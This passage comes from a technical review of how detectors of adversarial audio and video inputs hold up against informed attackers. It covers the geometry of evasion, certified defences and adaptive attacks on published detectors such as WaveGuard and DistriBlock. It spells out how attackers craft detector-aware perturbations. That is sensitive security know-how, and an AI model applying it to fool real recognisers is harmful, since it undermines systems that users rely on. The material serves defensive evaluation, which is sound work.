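| Sound only, unaware | (0.95, 0.32, 0, 0) | 3.16 | 0.95 |
| Sound only, evading | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0 |

The last two rows describe an attacker who can alter only the sound. To evade the detector, this attacker has to leave a₁, the most useful feature, unchanged, and loses more than two thirds of the effect. An attacker who controls both streams can raise a₁ and hide the change by raising v₁ with it. In this example, the joint attack evades detection with little loss of effect, and the detector would be a far better defence against the audio-only attacker.

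In the second row, the changes to a₂ and v₂ are also equal, but only because the recogniser gives them the same weight. The detector ignores both, so they could differ by any amount.

The general formula follows from the same steps. Let θ be the angle between w and u. The part of w at right angles to u has length ‖w‖ sin θ. Any change with no effect on the detector is itself at right angles to u, so only that part of w contributes to its effect, and the best such change raises the recogniser's score by ‖w‖ sin θ per unit of budget. The unaware attack achieves ‖w‖. The evading attacker must therefore multiply the budget by

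1 / sin θ = 1 / √(1 − cos² θ).

Here cos θ = 2 / (√12 · √2) = 0.41, so cos² θ = 1/6 and the factor is 1.095, as before. Evasion needs 0.5% more budget at a cosine of 0.1 and 15% more at 0.5. It needs more than twice the budget at 0.9 and seven times the budget at 0.99.

The same cosine determines how clearly the detector picks up the unaware attack, because with a budget of 1 that attack creates a mismatch of ‖u‖ cos θ. When the cosine is small, this mismatch grows in proportion to it, but the extra budget needed for evasion grows only in proportion to its square. A detector can therefore separate unaware attacks from clean recordings almost perfectly and still be evaded with little extra budget. If the mismatch in clean recordings had a standard deviation of 0.1, the unaware attack's mismatch of 0.58 would lie nearly six standard deviations out, but an informed attacker could eliminate it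 with a 9.5% larger budget. After examining ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner concluded that properties researchers had believed to be intrinsic to adversarial inputs were not. The mismatch in the linear example is such a property, because the most direct attack produces it but a slightly less direct one avoids it.

The attacker can leave some of the mismatch in place. If the detector tolerates a mismatch of 0.3 to avoid flagging clean recordings, the best attack uses that allowance and raises the recogniser's score by 3.39, only 2% less than the unaware attack.

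### What real networks change

Recognisers and detectors are not linear, so w and u are only their gradients at one recording, and both change as the attacker changes the recording. Suppose the detector's score also included the square of a₂. At the clean recording, where a₂ is zero, this term's gradient would be zero and the calculation would come out as before, but the evading change would raise the detector's score by 0.32², or about 0.1. An attacker therefore has to take small steps and recalculate both gradients after each one, as orthogonal projected gradient descent does. The accepted region may also be so curved or broken up that following gradients fails to find inputs that beat both networks, even though such inputs exist.

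Having many dimensions tends to favour the attacker. One second of speech has 16,000 samples, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of around 1/√16,000, or 0.008. Evading the detector would then require a perturbation only about 0.003% larger. The gradients of a recogniser and a detector aren't random directions, since both networks respond to speech, and their cosine could be much larger. But a detector can catch unaware attacks even when the cosine is small, if it is very sensitive. In the example, that means a large ‖u‖, which doesn't change the size of the perturbation needed for evasion.

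The formula also assumes a Euclidean budget. Under an L-infinity budget of 1, the unaware attacker in the example raises every feature by 1, because every entry of w is positive. The mismatch is then zero, so evasion requires no extra budget. If the recogniser's weight on v₁ were −1 instead of 1, the unaware attacker would lower v₁ and create a mismatch of 2. Removing it would cut the rise in the recogniser's score from 6 to 4, so the attacker would need 50% more budget to get the original rise. For a real pair of networks, the extra budget has to be measured.

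Evasion becomes harder as the cosine approaches 1, when the detector measures almost the same thing that the recogniser uses to decide. At exactly 1, no change can affect the recogniser without also moving the detector's score. Clean recordings with different correct answers would have different scores, so the detector would have to accept both the range typical of "yes" and the range typical of "no", and reject everything in between. If the gap between these ranges were wider than the attacker could cross, evasion would be impossible. But instead of just rejecting a recording whose score fell in the gap, the system could give the answer whose accepted range was closer.

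### Why a good detector implies a good classifier

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Florian Tramèr turns this observation into a theorem. He calls a detector robust on a clean input x, at distance ε, if it accepts x and labels it correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly labels every other input within ε. The theorem converts any such detector into a classifier that never rejects and withstands attacks at distance ε/2. When the classifier receives an input z, it does the following:

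1. Run the detector on z. If the detector accepts z, return its label.
2. If not, search for any input within ε/2 of z that the detector accepts, and return the label of that input.
3. If there is none, guess.

To prove this, suppose the detector is robust at distance ε on x, and an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce z. If the detector accepts z, the label is correct, because z is within ε of x. If it rejects z, the search for an accepted input within ε/2 of z must succeed, because x is one. Any input z′ that the search finds is within ε of x by the triangle inequality, and the detector accepts it, so its label is correct. The classifier therefore withstands attacks at ε/2 on every input where the detector withstands them at ε, and it makes no more errors on clean inputs than the detector does.

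Suppose inputs lie on a line, with a clean "yes" at 0 and a clean "no" at 10. The detector accepts anything within 1 of either and rejects the rest. It is robust at distance 8, since it rejects a "yes" moved by 8. If the classifier receives an input at 4, it searches from 0 to 8. In that range, the detector accepts only inputs between 0 and 1, so the classifier answers "yes".

Tramèr points out that error-correcting codes work the same way. A code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. If a sender repeats each bit three times, a receiver who gets 110 knows that something went wrong, whether one or two bits flipped, but majority vote recovers the original bit only if one flipped.

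The construction is inefficient because of the search in step 2. The detector is a neural network, and no known method is guaranteed to find an accepted input near a given point in reasonable time. Trying every possibility is infeasible, since a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with each of its 3,072 values free to move by up to 4 in either direction, has about 9³⁰⁷², or 10²⁹³¹, candidates. A gradient search would be faster but could miss the accepted inputs.

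Tramèr argues that the classifier matters even though nobody can run it, because constructing it takes no more training data than the detector did, and data, rather than computation, seems to limit robust classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, training on adversarial examples already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images. The classifiers fail on new images, and nobody knows how to fix that with more computation alone. He leaves open the possibility that someone will find a way, which would make a strong detector less surprising.

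The converse also holds. A classifier that withstands attacks at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an input whenever another input within ε/2 of it gets a different label. Suppose an attacker moved x by ε and the detector accepted the result with a wrong label. Then every input within ε/2 of the result would have the same wrong label, including the one halfway back to x. That input is within ε/2 of x, so the classifier could not have been robust at x. The detector also rejects any clean input near which the classifier's label changes, so its accuracy on clean inputs can fall as low as the classifier's accuracy under attack.

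Measured by perturbation budget, detection is easier than classification by a factor of two. Known limits on robust classifiers also apply to detectors, with the same factor, provided those limits do not depend on computing power. One such limit is that, for some tasks, robustness necessarily reduces accuracy on clean inputs. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves directly that classifiers that can abstain face a similar trade-off, whatever rule they use to decide when to abstain.

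The theorem holds for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, so it covers joint attacks on sound and picture. For a joint attack, the distance can be the larger of ‖dₐ‖ / εₐ and ‖dᵥ‖ / εᵥ. If a detector withstands every joint attack within both budgets, then there is a classifier that withstands every joint attack within half of each budget. In an adversarial patch attack, the attacker repaints one small area of a picture. The theorem does not cover these attacks if their size is measured by the number of adjoining pixels repainted, because that measure does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

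### Checking published claims

Reviewers can use the theorem to check a new detector before anyone attacks it. They halve the perturbation budget and ask whether they would believe a classifier that claimed the same robust accuracy. Tramèr gives the example of a detector that is claimed to have 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, meaning that an attack can change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The claim implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, when the best at the time reached about 79%.

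He applied the check to 14 published detectors of adversarial images. Most of their papers did not report robust accuracy as he defined it, so he estimated a lower bound by subtracting three error rates from 100%: the share of clean images flagged, the share of adversarial images missed, and the classifier's ordinary error. This counts some images twice, so it tends to understate the claimed robustness. Even so, the claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than the best available.

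Some of the gaps were very large. Miller and colleagues claimed 75% robust accuracy for their detector on CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 2.9, while the best classifier at half that budget reached 30%. Raghuram and colleagues had tested their detector against adaptive attacks, and their results on CIFAR-10 implied robust accuracy of at least 56%, against 10% for the best classifier. On handwritten digits, they claimed at least 74% at a budget of 8.9. The attack in their test cannot have been close to the strongest possible, because that budget is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could replace one digit with another.

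Other gaps, such as 98% against 94% or 7% against 5%, were small enough to leave room for doubt. The comparison also treats results against fixed attacks as claims about every attack, which the researchers may not have meant. Most of the 14 papers included no adaptive attack, and Tramèr considers this the main reason for the implausible numbers. A detector can also pass the check without being robust. One of the two that passed, by Roth and colleagues, was among the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues had already circumvented.

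The detector by Ma and colleagues would be hard to check in this way. They reported AUC and F1, and Tramèr left out detectors for which only an AUC was reported, because an AUC gives no useful bound on robust accuracy. A reviewer would also need to know how well the best audiovisual recognisers withstand joint attacks at half the budget.

### Detection with a proof

Some defences come with a certificate, a proof that no change to a particular input within the budget leads to an accepted wrong answer, even if the attacker knows all the weights. Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, certified a classifier that rejects an input when an extra output, "abstain", gets the highest score.

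Their proofs use interval bound propagation, which tracks how far every number in the network could move:

1. Replace each input value by an interval, from ε below it to ε above it.
2. For each layer, calculate the lowest and highest value that each unit could take, given the intervals from the layer before.
3. At the output, check that for every wrong class k, the score of either the correct class or abstain is at least as high as the score of k throughout the intervals.

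For an ordinary classifier, the correct class must have the highest score over the whole range of inputs being checked. With the reject option, abstain may have the highest score wherever the correct class does not. The larger of two scores is never below a weighted average of them, so if some fixed weighting of the correct-class and abstain scores stays above the score of class k over the whole range, the classifier never chooses class k.

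The intervals are often much too wide. Suppose two units both copy an input that lies between 1 and 3, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the method treats the units as independent and gives an interval from −2 to 2. These errors build up from layer to layer, so the method may fail to certify an input even when no attack on it could succeed. Researchers therefore train the network to keep its intervals narrow, which somewhat reduces its accuracy.

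On CIFAR-10, Sheikholeslami and colleagues reported an error of 55.6% on clean images and a provable error below 63.63% at a budget of 8/255. So the network labelled about 44% of clean images correctly, and for at least 36% of images no attack within the budget could get a wrong label accepted. At 16/255, those two percentages fell to about 34% and 32%. Ordinary classifiers label well over 90% of clean images correctly, so this detector would be hard to use in a product. Unlike most results for detectors, though, the 36% is a lower bound that better attacks within the budget cannot reduce.

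These numbers also fit the theorem closely. Tramèr compared them with those of a certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues, which has no reject option, at half the detector's budget. The classifier reached 39% at 4/255, and the detector reached 37%, by his rounding, at 8/255. The classifier reached 33% at 8/255, and the detector reached 32% at 16/255. He cautions that the comparison means less for certified defences, because unlimited computation could certainly improve a certificate. For example, one could prove an existing classifier robust by checking every input within the budget.

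A single abstain output may not capture every kind of adversarial change. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022) gave the network several abstain outputs. At first, adding more stopped helping after about four on CIFAR-10, because many of them detected the same adversarial images while others went unused. With ten, the network did worse than with one. A training penalty for unused outputs solved this, and the paper reports certified accuracy more than 5% higher on CIFAR-10 than with a single abstain output.

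Its results for deep networks are harder to interpret. At 8/255, one table lists errors of 60.29% for the new method and 63.63% for the original, both labeled as the success rate of a PGD attack. But 63.63% is exactly the provable error that Sheikholeslami and colleagues had published. If 60.29% is a PGD success rate, it shows only how one attack performed, and the new method's provable error could be higher.

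### Guarantees for sound and picture together

None of these certificates was designed for two streams. In principle, interval bound propagation could start with wide intervals for the sound and narrow ones for the picture, but the intervals would grow over the many layers of a large audiovisual network. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) describe *MMCert* as the first certified defence for models that combine several kinds of input. It protects the recogniser's answer by voting and has no detector.

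The attacker knows everything about the model and may change up to r₁ picture frames and r₂ audio frames in any way. The defence draws a small random sample of frames from each stream, runs the recogniser on only those frames, repeats this many times, and outputs the most common answer. If the attacker has altered only a few frames, most samples contain none of them, so most votes cannot change.

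The main test used RAVDESS, a collection of clips of actors expressing emotions. Each clip had 108 picture frames and 79,380 audio frames, and each sample contained 5 of the former and 1,000 of the latter. If the attacker alters 8 frames in each stream, the chance that a sample avoids all the altered picture frames is about 68%, and for the audio frames it is about 90%. Let q be the chance of avoiding both, here about 61%. In the worst case, all the remaining 39% of votes go from the winner to the runner-up. The certificate therefore requires, apart from a tiny rounding correction, that

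winner's share − runner-up's share ≥ 2(1 − q),

which comes to a lead of 78 percentage points. Wang and colleagues could certify a correct answer for more than 40% of test clips at this level. An earlier method, which pooled the frames of both streams and sampled from the mixture, certified none.

With 10 altered frames in each stream, certified accuracy dropped abruptly to zero, probably because the researchers drew only 100 samples per clip. Certification at that level requires a 93-point lead. With eight emotions and the researchers' confidence level, even 100 matching votes would guarantee only that the winner's true share was above about 91%, which is too low to ensure that lead. More samples might have allowed some clips to be certified, but would have required running the recogniser many more times. At 10 frames per stream, certified accuracy stayed above 40% against attackers who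 could only add frames and above 60% against those who could only delete them.

MMCert's guarantee is much narrower for sound than for pictures. It allows the attacker to completely replace eight of 108 picture frames, which is a noticeable part of a clip. An "audio frame" here appears to be a single sample, since 79,380 of them make exactly 3.6 seconds of sound at 22,050 samples per second. Eight audio frames therefore last about a third of a millisecond. The guarantee does not cover attacks like those Ma and colleagues used, which can make small changes to samples and pixels throughout a clip.

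Randomised smoothing is better suited to small changes spread over the whole input. The defender adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes a vote among the model's outputs, and the certificate bounds how much a small change could shift that vote. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies models that take pictures and text, but only against changes to the picture. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) derived a certificate for an attacker who both replaces words in the text and makes small changes to the picture. They tested it on safety filters that judge text and pictures together, where a caption and a picture that are harmless separately may be harmful together. Sound and video are both continuous signals, so a certificate for them would not need the part of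 this method that deals with words.

For audio, what a certificate guarantees depends on where the defender adds the noise. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) distinguishes adding noise to the sound wave from adding it to acoustic features computed from the wave, and treats the resulting guarantees as different claims about robustness. A small change to the wave may be a large change to the features, so a certificate for the features does not automatically cover an attacker who edits the sound file. A guarantee for a lip-sync detector would have to hold for the files the attacker alters and cover the detector's comparison of the audio and video streams. Jain and colleagues say that end-to-end certification of systems that combine several kinds of input is still a challenge.

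## Tests by the detectors' own authors with informed attackers

Without a robustness certificate, researchers can only estimate how well their detector withstands an informed attacker, usually by attacking it themselves. They have everything such an attacker could want, including the detector's weights and threshold. But they have less reason than a real attacker to try something else when an attack fails, because the failure already gives them a publishable result.

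A detection rate from such a test means little unless the reader also knows how often the altered recordings still fooled the recogniser, how many clean recordings the detector flagged, and how large the changes were. A detector that forces the attacker to add a lot of noise may be useful even if the attacker eventually evades it.

### Detectors that run the recogniser twice

Several detectors run the recogniser on both the recording and a modified copy, and flag the recording if the two answers differ too much. This is similar to the speaker-verification defences that process a recording and check how much the score changes.

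For video, *AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) makes the modified copy from earlier frames. It estimates optical flow, the apparent motion of each point from one frame to the next, and uses it to construct "pseudo frames" that approximate the current frame. The detector flags the real frame if the recogniser's output for it is inconsistent with the output for the pseudo frames. The method can handle outputs more complicated than a single label. Xiao and colleagues tested it on action recognition, object detection, human pose estimation and semantic segmentation (assigning every pixel to a kind of object). It detected more than 95% of adversarial frames and took between 0.03 and 0.4 seconds.

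They then gave the attacker access to the detector. The attack used expectation over transformation, which averages the loss over many random versions of a transformation to find a change that works on most of them. According to the abstract, the detection rate stayed "almost the same". Changes designed to defeat one optical-flow estimator were also hard to transfer to another, so keeping the choice of estimator secret might help the defender.

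This detector may plausibly be hard to evade, because the attacker needs matching wrong outputs for the real frame and for pseudo frames that the flow has shifted and distorted. But the detection rate would also stay the same if suitable changes existed and the attack failed to find them. Averaging deals with randomness in a defence but doesn't guarantee a useful gradient through an optical-flow estimator.

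*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) compares the transcript of a speech recording x with that of a transformed version g(x). It measures the difference by the character error rate, which is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one transcript into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. "Call me back" and "call my back" differ by one edit in twelve characters, a rate of 0.08. The thresholds for flagging a recording lay between 0.26 and 0.48, depending on the transformation and the recogniser.

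They tried five transformations:

- Downsampling reduces the recording from 16,000 samples per second to 6,000 and fills in the missing samples by interpolation.
- Quantisation rounds every sample to one of 64 levels.
- Filtering weakens the lowest and highest frequencies.
- Mel inversion reduces the sound to its energy in 80 frequency bands, spaced to suit human hearing, and rebuilds a recording from those energies.
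- Linear predictive coding (LPC) describes each 25-millisecond stretch of speech by a filter that imitates the vocal tract, then passes random noise through the filters to produce speech again.

All five worked well against attacks that did not take the detector into account. On 100 clips from the Common Voice collection, each classified at least 98.5% of recordings correctly under Carlini and Wagner's attack. Accuracy was lower (83% to 92%) under a universal attack, which adds the same noise to every clip and is meant only to garble the transcript. The garbled transcript stays closer to the original than a chosen phrase would, so there is less difference to detect.

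An informed attacker needs both versions of the recording to give the target phrase t. Hussain and colleagues therefore searched for a change d that makes

loss(x + d, t) + loss(g(x + d), t)

small while keeping every sample of d below a cap. They took 5,000 steps for each clip and cut the cap by a fifth whenever both transcripts matched the phrase exactly. The attacker knew everything about the defence. For LPC, this even included the random noise that the detector would use, which a deployed system could draw afresh each time.

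### How much noise evasion takes

Hussain and colleagues first capped the noise at 500, on a scale where samples run from −32,768 to 32,767, and raised the cap for the two transformations that withstood the attack. Loudness below means the peak of the noise relative to the peak of the clip.

| Transformation | Starting cap | Average peak of the noise | Relative loudness | Exact phrase from x + d | Exact phrase from g(x + d) | AUC |
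|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 500 | 81 | −45.3 dB | 100% | – | – |
| Filtering | 500 | 92 | −44.1 dB | 91% | 72% | 0.45 |
| Quantisation | 500 | 215 | −36.7 dB | 100% | 81% | 0.11 |
| Downsampling | 500 | 342 | −32.7 dB | 100% | 78% | 0.31 |
| Mel inversion | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 34% | 0% | 0.97 |
| LPC | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 43% | 0% | 0.94 |
| Mel inversion | 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 53% | 0% | 0.92 |
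| LPC | 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 72% | 0% | 0.77 |
| Mel inversion | 4,000 | 2,461 | −15.1 dB | 100% | 31% | 0.48 |
| LPC | 4,000 | 2,167 | −16.7 dB | 100% | 73% | 0.21 |

The filter had detected attacks designed without regard to it almost perfectly, but evading it took only 14% more noise than attacking the recogniser alone, much as in the linear example.

Several AUCs are well below 0.5, which means attacked recordings tended to look less suspicious than clean ones. Transforming ordinary speech usually changes a few letters in its transcript. The attacker, however, pushes the transcripts from before and after the transformation towards the same phrase, and can make them agree better than those of a clean clip.

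Mel inversion and LPC were much harder to defeat. To bring the AUC below 0.5, the attacker used noise that peaked 30 times as high for mel inversion, and 27 times as high for LPC, as for an undefended recogniser. Noise at that level peaks at about a sixth of the height of the speech, and a listener would hear it. Hussain and colleagues suggest that this is because both transformations keep roughly the information that people use to understand speech. A change must alter that information to affect the second transcript, so it is hard to keep inaudible. Rounding samples or weakening some frequencies can let through more changes that people would miss.

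Hussain and colleagues amplified the noise to a peak of 8,000 in attacks that did not take the detector into account, and both detectors still classified at least 98.5% of recordings correctly. Attacks evaded the detectors only when the attacker included the transformation in the calculation.

However, an AUC of 0.5 is a generous definition of when a detector breaks, because an attacker may need only one recording to get through. The number of attacked clips that got through can be calculated from the published accuracies. With mel inversion and LPC, the detector classified all 100 clean clips correctly in the unaware test, and the researchers kept the same thresholds for the adaptive test, so all of its errors there must be missed attacks. At a cap of 500, it missed 9 of 100 attacked clips with mel inversion (95.5% accuracy) and 28 with LPC (86%). At a cap of 1,000, it missed 32 and 55,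 respectively.

Some of these clips were only partial successes because they did not produce the exact phrase. But with LPC at a cap of 1,000, 72 clips produced the phrase and 55 escaped detection, so at least 27 did both. Their noise peaked at −23.5 dB, which is audible but less than half the level at which Hussain and colleagues considered the defence completely broken.

In *DistriBlock*, Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023) detect attacks without a second transcript. At each step, a speech recogniser assigns a probability to every item in its vocabulary, which may be made up of letters or fragments of words. They expected an attack to make the recogniser less certain, which should show in these probabilities. For each step they calculated six statistics, including the entropy (a measure of how widely the probability is spread) and the difference from the next step's probabilities. They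 summarised each statistic over the recording in four ways, which gave 24 possible scores.

The simplest detector fits a bell curve to the values of one score on clean recordings and flags any recording whose score would be unlikely under that curve. The score that worked best on average was the median probability at each step, averaged over the recording. The researchers say they do not yet understand why the median works so well. Other versions took a majority vote among several scores or fed them to a small neural network.

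The tests covered seven speech recognisers for English, German, Italian and Mandarin. For attacks of Carlini and Wagner's type that did not take the detector into account, the simplest detector had an average AUC of 0.989 in distinguishing adversarial audio from clean speech, and 0.970 when the clean speech had background noise.

To attack the detector, Pizarro and colleagues started from recordings that already fooled the recogniser and took 1,000 more steps to reduce

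0.7 · L(x + d) + 0.3 · |s(x + d) − m|,

where L is the ordinary attack loss, s is the detector's score and m is the average score of clean recordings. Nearly every recording still produced the target phrase, and the average accuracy of the different detectors fell to between 45% and 61%, with 50% being chance. The noise became much louder. On average for each recogniser, it had peaked between −54 and −31 dB, and now it peaked between −18 and −5 dB.

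The researchers then used the noise to detect the attacks. They removed frequencies above 7,000 Hz, applied a standard noise-reduction program and compared the transcripts before and after, much as WaveGuard does. This method correctly identified between 88% and 97% of recordings, averaged over the seven recognisers. They concluded that informed attacks are either still detectable by DistriBlock or noisy enough to be detected by filtering the audio and comparing transcripts.

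There are two reasons to doubt this. First, the attack did not take the filter into account, so the second step of the defence was tested only against an attacker unaware of it. Hussain and colleagues had already found that an attacker who knows about a filter can get past it with little extra noise. Their filter was simpler, and noise reduction may be harder to evade, but only an attack on the detector and filter together could show whether it is.

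The second reason is a different attack, reported in the paper's appendix, that targeted two of the scores at once. It was far quieter than the main attack but still brought the detector close to chance on three of the seven recognisers.

| Recogniser | Noise, unaware attack | Noise, main adaptive attack | Noise, quieter adaptive attack | AUC under the quieter attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin, wav2vec | −31.4 dB | −4.6 dB | −29.8 dB | 0.52 |
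| German, wav2vec | −50.9 dB | −11.2 dB | −41.7 dB | 0.44 |
| Mandarin, transformer | −49.4 dB | −9.5 dB | −35.5 dB | 0.53 |

For the first recogniser, 1.6 dB of extra noise made the detector useless. The other two needed more, but the noise stayed below −31 dB, a level Carlini and Wagner compare to the background noise of a quiet room. On the remaining four recognisers, the AUC stayed between 0.76 and 0.87. These AUCs are for a single bell-curve detector, and the neural network or a vote among several scores might have done better. The filter might also catch the quieter recordings, since ordinary adversarial noise rarely survives filtering. Even so, the results do not support the general claim that evading DistriBlock requires obvious noise.

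### When the attack is the weak part

How researchers set up an attack can determine whether a detector appears to work. Hussain and colleagues found this when testing LPC. The attack needs a gradient through the transformation, which ordinary signal-processing code does not supply, so they first used a common workaround called the straight-through estimator. It runs the real transformation to calculate the loss but treats the transformation as having no effect when calculating the gradient.

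This approximation was good enough to defeat quantisation and filtering. With LPC, the detector still caught every attack, even when the researchers raised the cap to 16,000 and the noise peaked 2 dB higher than the speech. The attack succeeded, with an average peak of 2,167, only after they wrote a version of LPC with a usable gradient. The first attempt alone could have led them to report that no amount of noise would defeat the detector.

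In the failed attack, about a third of the characters on average were wrong even in the transcript of the untransformed recording, which might have warned the researchers that the attack itself was faulty. Fooling the recogniser alone takes a peak perturbation of only 81, so an attacker allowed 16,000 should manage that half of the task easily. The misleading gradient for the transformed copy had apparently spoiled the whole search.

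Pizarro and colleagues tried six settings for their attack on DistriBlock, and the results varied widely. In one, they penalised differences between the clean and altered recordings in how the probabilities changed from step to step. The detector's AUC stayed above 0.95 on all six recognisers in the table of results. But for the German recogniser, the published noise measurements and AUC were identical to those of the recordings from which the attack started. The attack seems to have made almost no progress, so its failure is weak evidence that the detector is robust. When they instead penalised the distance from the average clean score, the AUC stayed above 0.95 on most recognisers if they reduced the permitted noise quickly, but fell below 0.5 on all of them if they left the permitted noise unchanged for the first 500 steps of the attack.

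To their credit, both teams kept looking for stronger attacks and published the weak ones too. When a paper reports only one failed attack, readers can't tell whether a better one would have succeeded.

### Two recent tests on images

More recent papers often include an informed attacker in the main evaluation, and sometimes in the detector's training. Two examples from the same team show how the design of such tests has developed, but they use only still images, so their numbers do not carry over directly to audio or video.

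Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, leave the image classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, to check its labels. The detector's score is one minus the probability the verifier gives the classifier's label. If the classifier labels an image "ship" and the verifier gives that label a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.9. The threshold depends on the label and is set to reject about 5% of clean images.

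During training, they repeatedly generated images that fooled the classifier and pushed the current verifier away from the correct label. The verifier then learned to recover that label. For the test, they counted an attack only if the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label and the change stayed within the allowed limit. They collected 1,000 such images for each attack and calculated the bypass rate, the share that the detector accepted. Counting only successful attacks avoids crediting a detector for rejecting attacks that had already failed.

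They also attacked four simpler detectors, each through its own score. With no pixel changing by more than 8 on a 0–255 scale, the results on three standard image collections were:

| Collection | Bypass rate for the verifier | Bypass rates for the simpler detectors |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 57% | 98–100% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 57% | 97–99% |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 51% | 100% |

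The simpler detectors were almost useless against attackers who took them into account. The verifier was clearly better, but it still accepted more than half of the successful attacks, even when they stayed within the budget the researchers had used in training. Most of the improvement came from training against informed attacks. When the researchers removed that part of the training on CIFAR-10, the bypass rate rose from 54% to 99.8%.

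The protection also depended on how the test measured the size of a change. Under an attack with an L2 budget of 3.0, the verifier accepted 96% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 and 95% on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, it therefore rejected about 4% of successful attacks, a lower rate than the 5.6% of clean images it rejected. Its AUC was still 0.65, so a detector can have an AUC above chance and still be useless at the chosen threshold.

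On STL-10, by contrast, the L2 attack had a bypass rate of only 38%, perhaps partly because of the image size. In a 32 by 32 pixel image with three colours, changing every value by 8 gives an L2 distance of 1.7 when the values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 3.0 allows considerably larger changes overall. At 96 by 96 pixels, the original size of STL-10 images, the same change gives a distance of 5.2. If the researchers kept that size, their L2 attack was much more tightly limited on STL-10 than on the other two collections.

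A detector that uses a classifier's internal features usually stops working when the owner replaces the classifier. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) keeps the main part of the detector and trains small additional networks to make the new classifier's features resemble those the detector was built to use. The method requires running both classifiers on every image.

They evaluated it on the same three collections with four attacks that aimed to fool the new classifier and the detector together. The attack objective was the classifier's loss minus the detector's loss for calling the image clean, with equal weights. The classifier's accuracy fell from 85% on clean images to 9% under attack. The detector's average AUC was 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier. At the fixed threshold, it classified 71% of images correctly.

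GraphRectify's AUC of 0.877 is surprisingly high for a detector trained only on attacks against the classifier. In *Learning to Verify*, the verifier's AUC fell to 0.01 without training against informed attacks, and a simple detector that also read internal features had AUCs between 0.03 and 0.37. GraphRectify's graph-based design might explain the difference, but a weaker attack might too.

The results for individual attacks make the second explanation more likely. The detector's AUC was 0.836 under single-step FGSM, 0.874 under 20 steps of PGD, and 0.912 under another gradient attack with 100 steps. The detector thus did better against attacks with more steps, although more steps should help an attacker evade it. The attack objective may be responsible, because it is the kind of weighted sum that Tramèr and colleagues warn against. An attack that concentrated on the detector once the classifier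 was fooled would be a fairer test. Vashagh and Razavi-Far list stronger adaptive attacks as future work.

### What forced distortion is worth

WaveGuard's result for mel inversion and LPC is the best evidence in the defenders' favour. Without a detector, the attacker could hide a command in noise well below the level of a quiet room, but with either transformation in place, even a thorough attack with complete knowledge needed clearly audible noise to get most recordings through. A user who hears hissing over a song may switch it off, a reviewer may reject the file, and a second detector may detect the noise.

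However, these measurements show how much noise a particular attack used, which may be more than evasion requires. Both teams' attacks sometimes went further than necessary. The AUC was 0.21 with LPC at the highest cap and between 0.25 and 0.43 under the main attack on DistriBlock, so the attacked recordings tended to score as more typical than clean ones. An attacker only needs them to be typical enough to pass, so an attack that stopped earlier could probably have succeeded with less noise. A failed attack at a lower level, such as WaveGuard's at a cap of 500, doesn't prove that every attack at that level would fail.

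Some attacks on speech recognisers also make noise harder to hear by placing it at times and frequencies where the speech masks it. Hussain and colleagues did not use masking in their own adaptive attack, though they describe an attack that does, and whose designers had confirmed with listeners that the noise was inaudible. Masking might not help much against mel inversion, which discards much of what people can't hear. It could make more difference against a detector like DistriBlock, which uses the recogniser's output and doesn't account for human hearing.

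Audible noise protects a system only if a listener finds it suspicious. A service that transcribes uploaded files may have no listener, and even an attentive listener may attribute the noise to a poor recording. Pizarro and colleagues mixed ordinary background noise into clean speech to imitate realistic conditions, and it peaked between about −8 and −5 dB. The noise from their main adaptive attack did not have a higher average peak than the background noise on any of the seven recognisers, though it had more energy overall on several.

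## Independent tests that overturned published detectors

Ma and colleagues took the idea for their lip-sync detector from an earlier audio-only detector. Its developers attacked it in several ways and concluded that it resisted attackers who knew about it. Two years later, other researchers evaded it every time, using an attack almost identical to one the developers had tried. They needed barely more noise than they would have with no detector in place.

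### Comparing a recording with its own beginning

Speech recognisers rely on context. DeepSpeech, for example, processes a recording in both directions, so its transcript of the first half depends partly on what comes later. With ordinary speech, the first half on its own still gives nearly the same words. But an attacker tunes the noise to the whole recording, so the planted phrase may come out garbled when the second half is missing.

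Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, built a detector on this difference. It transcribes the whole recording, then transcribes the beginning on its own and compares the result with the opening words of the full transcript. For one clean clip, the full transcript was "then good bye said the rats and they went home" and the first half alone was transcribed as "then good bye said the raps", so one word in six differed. For an adversarial clip, the full transcript was "this is an adversarial example", but the first half alone was transcribed as "thes on adequate", so all three words differed.

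Using the share of wrong words as its score, the prefix check had an AUC of 0.936 on Common Voice clips and 0.930 on LibriSpeech against Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech. A small detection network that Yang and colleagues trained on clean and adversarial recordings for comparison reached only 0.712 and 0.645. The prefix check also caught every adversarial song in a set from a different attack.

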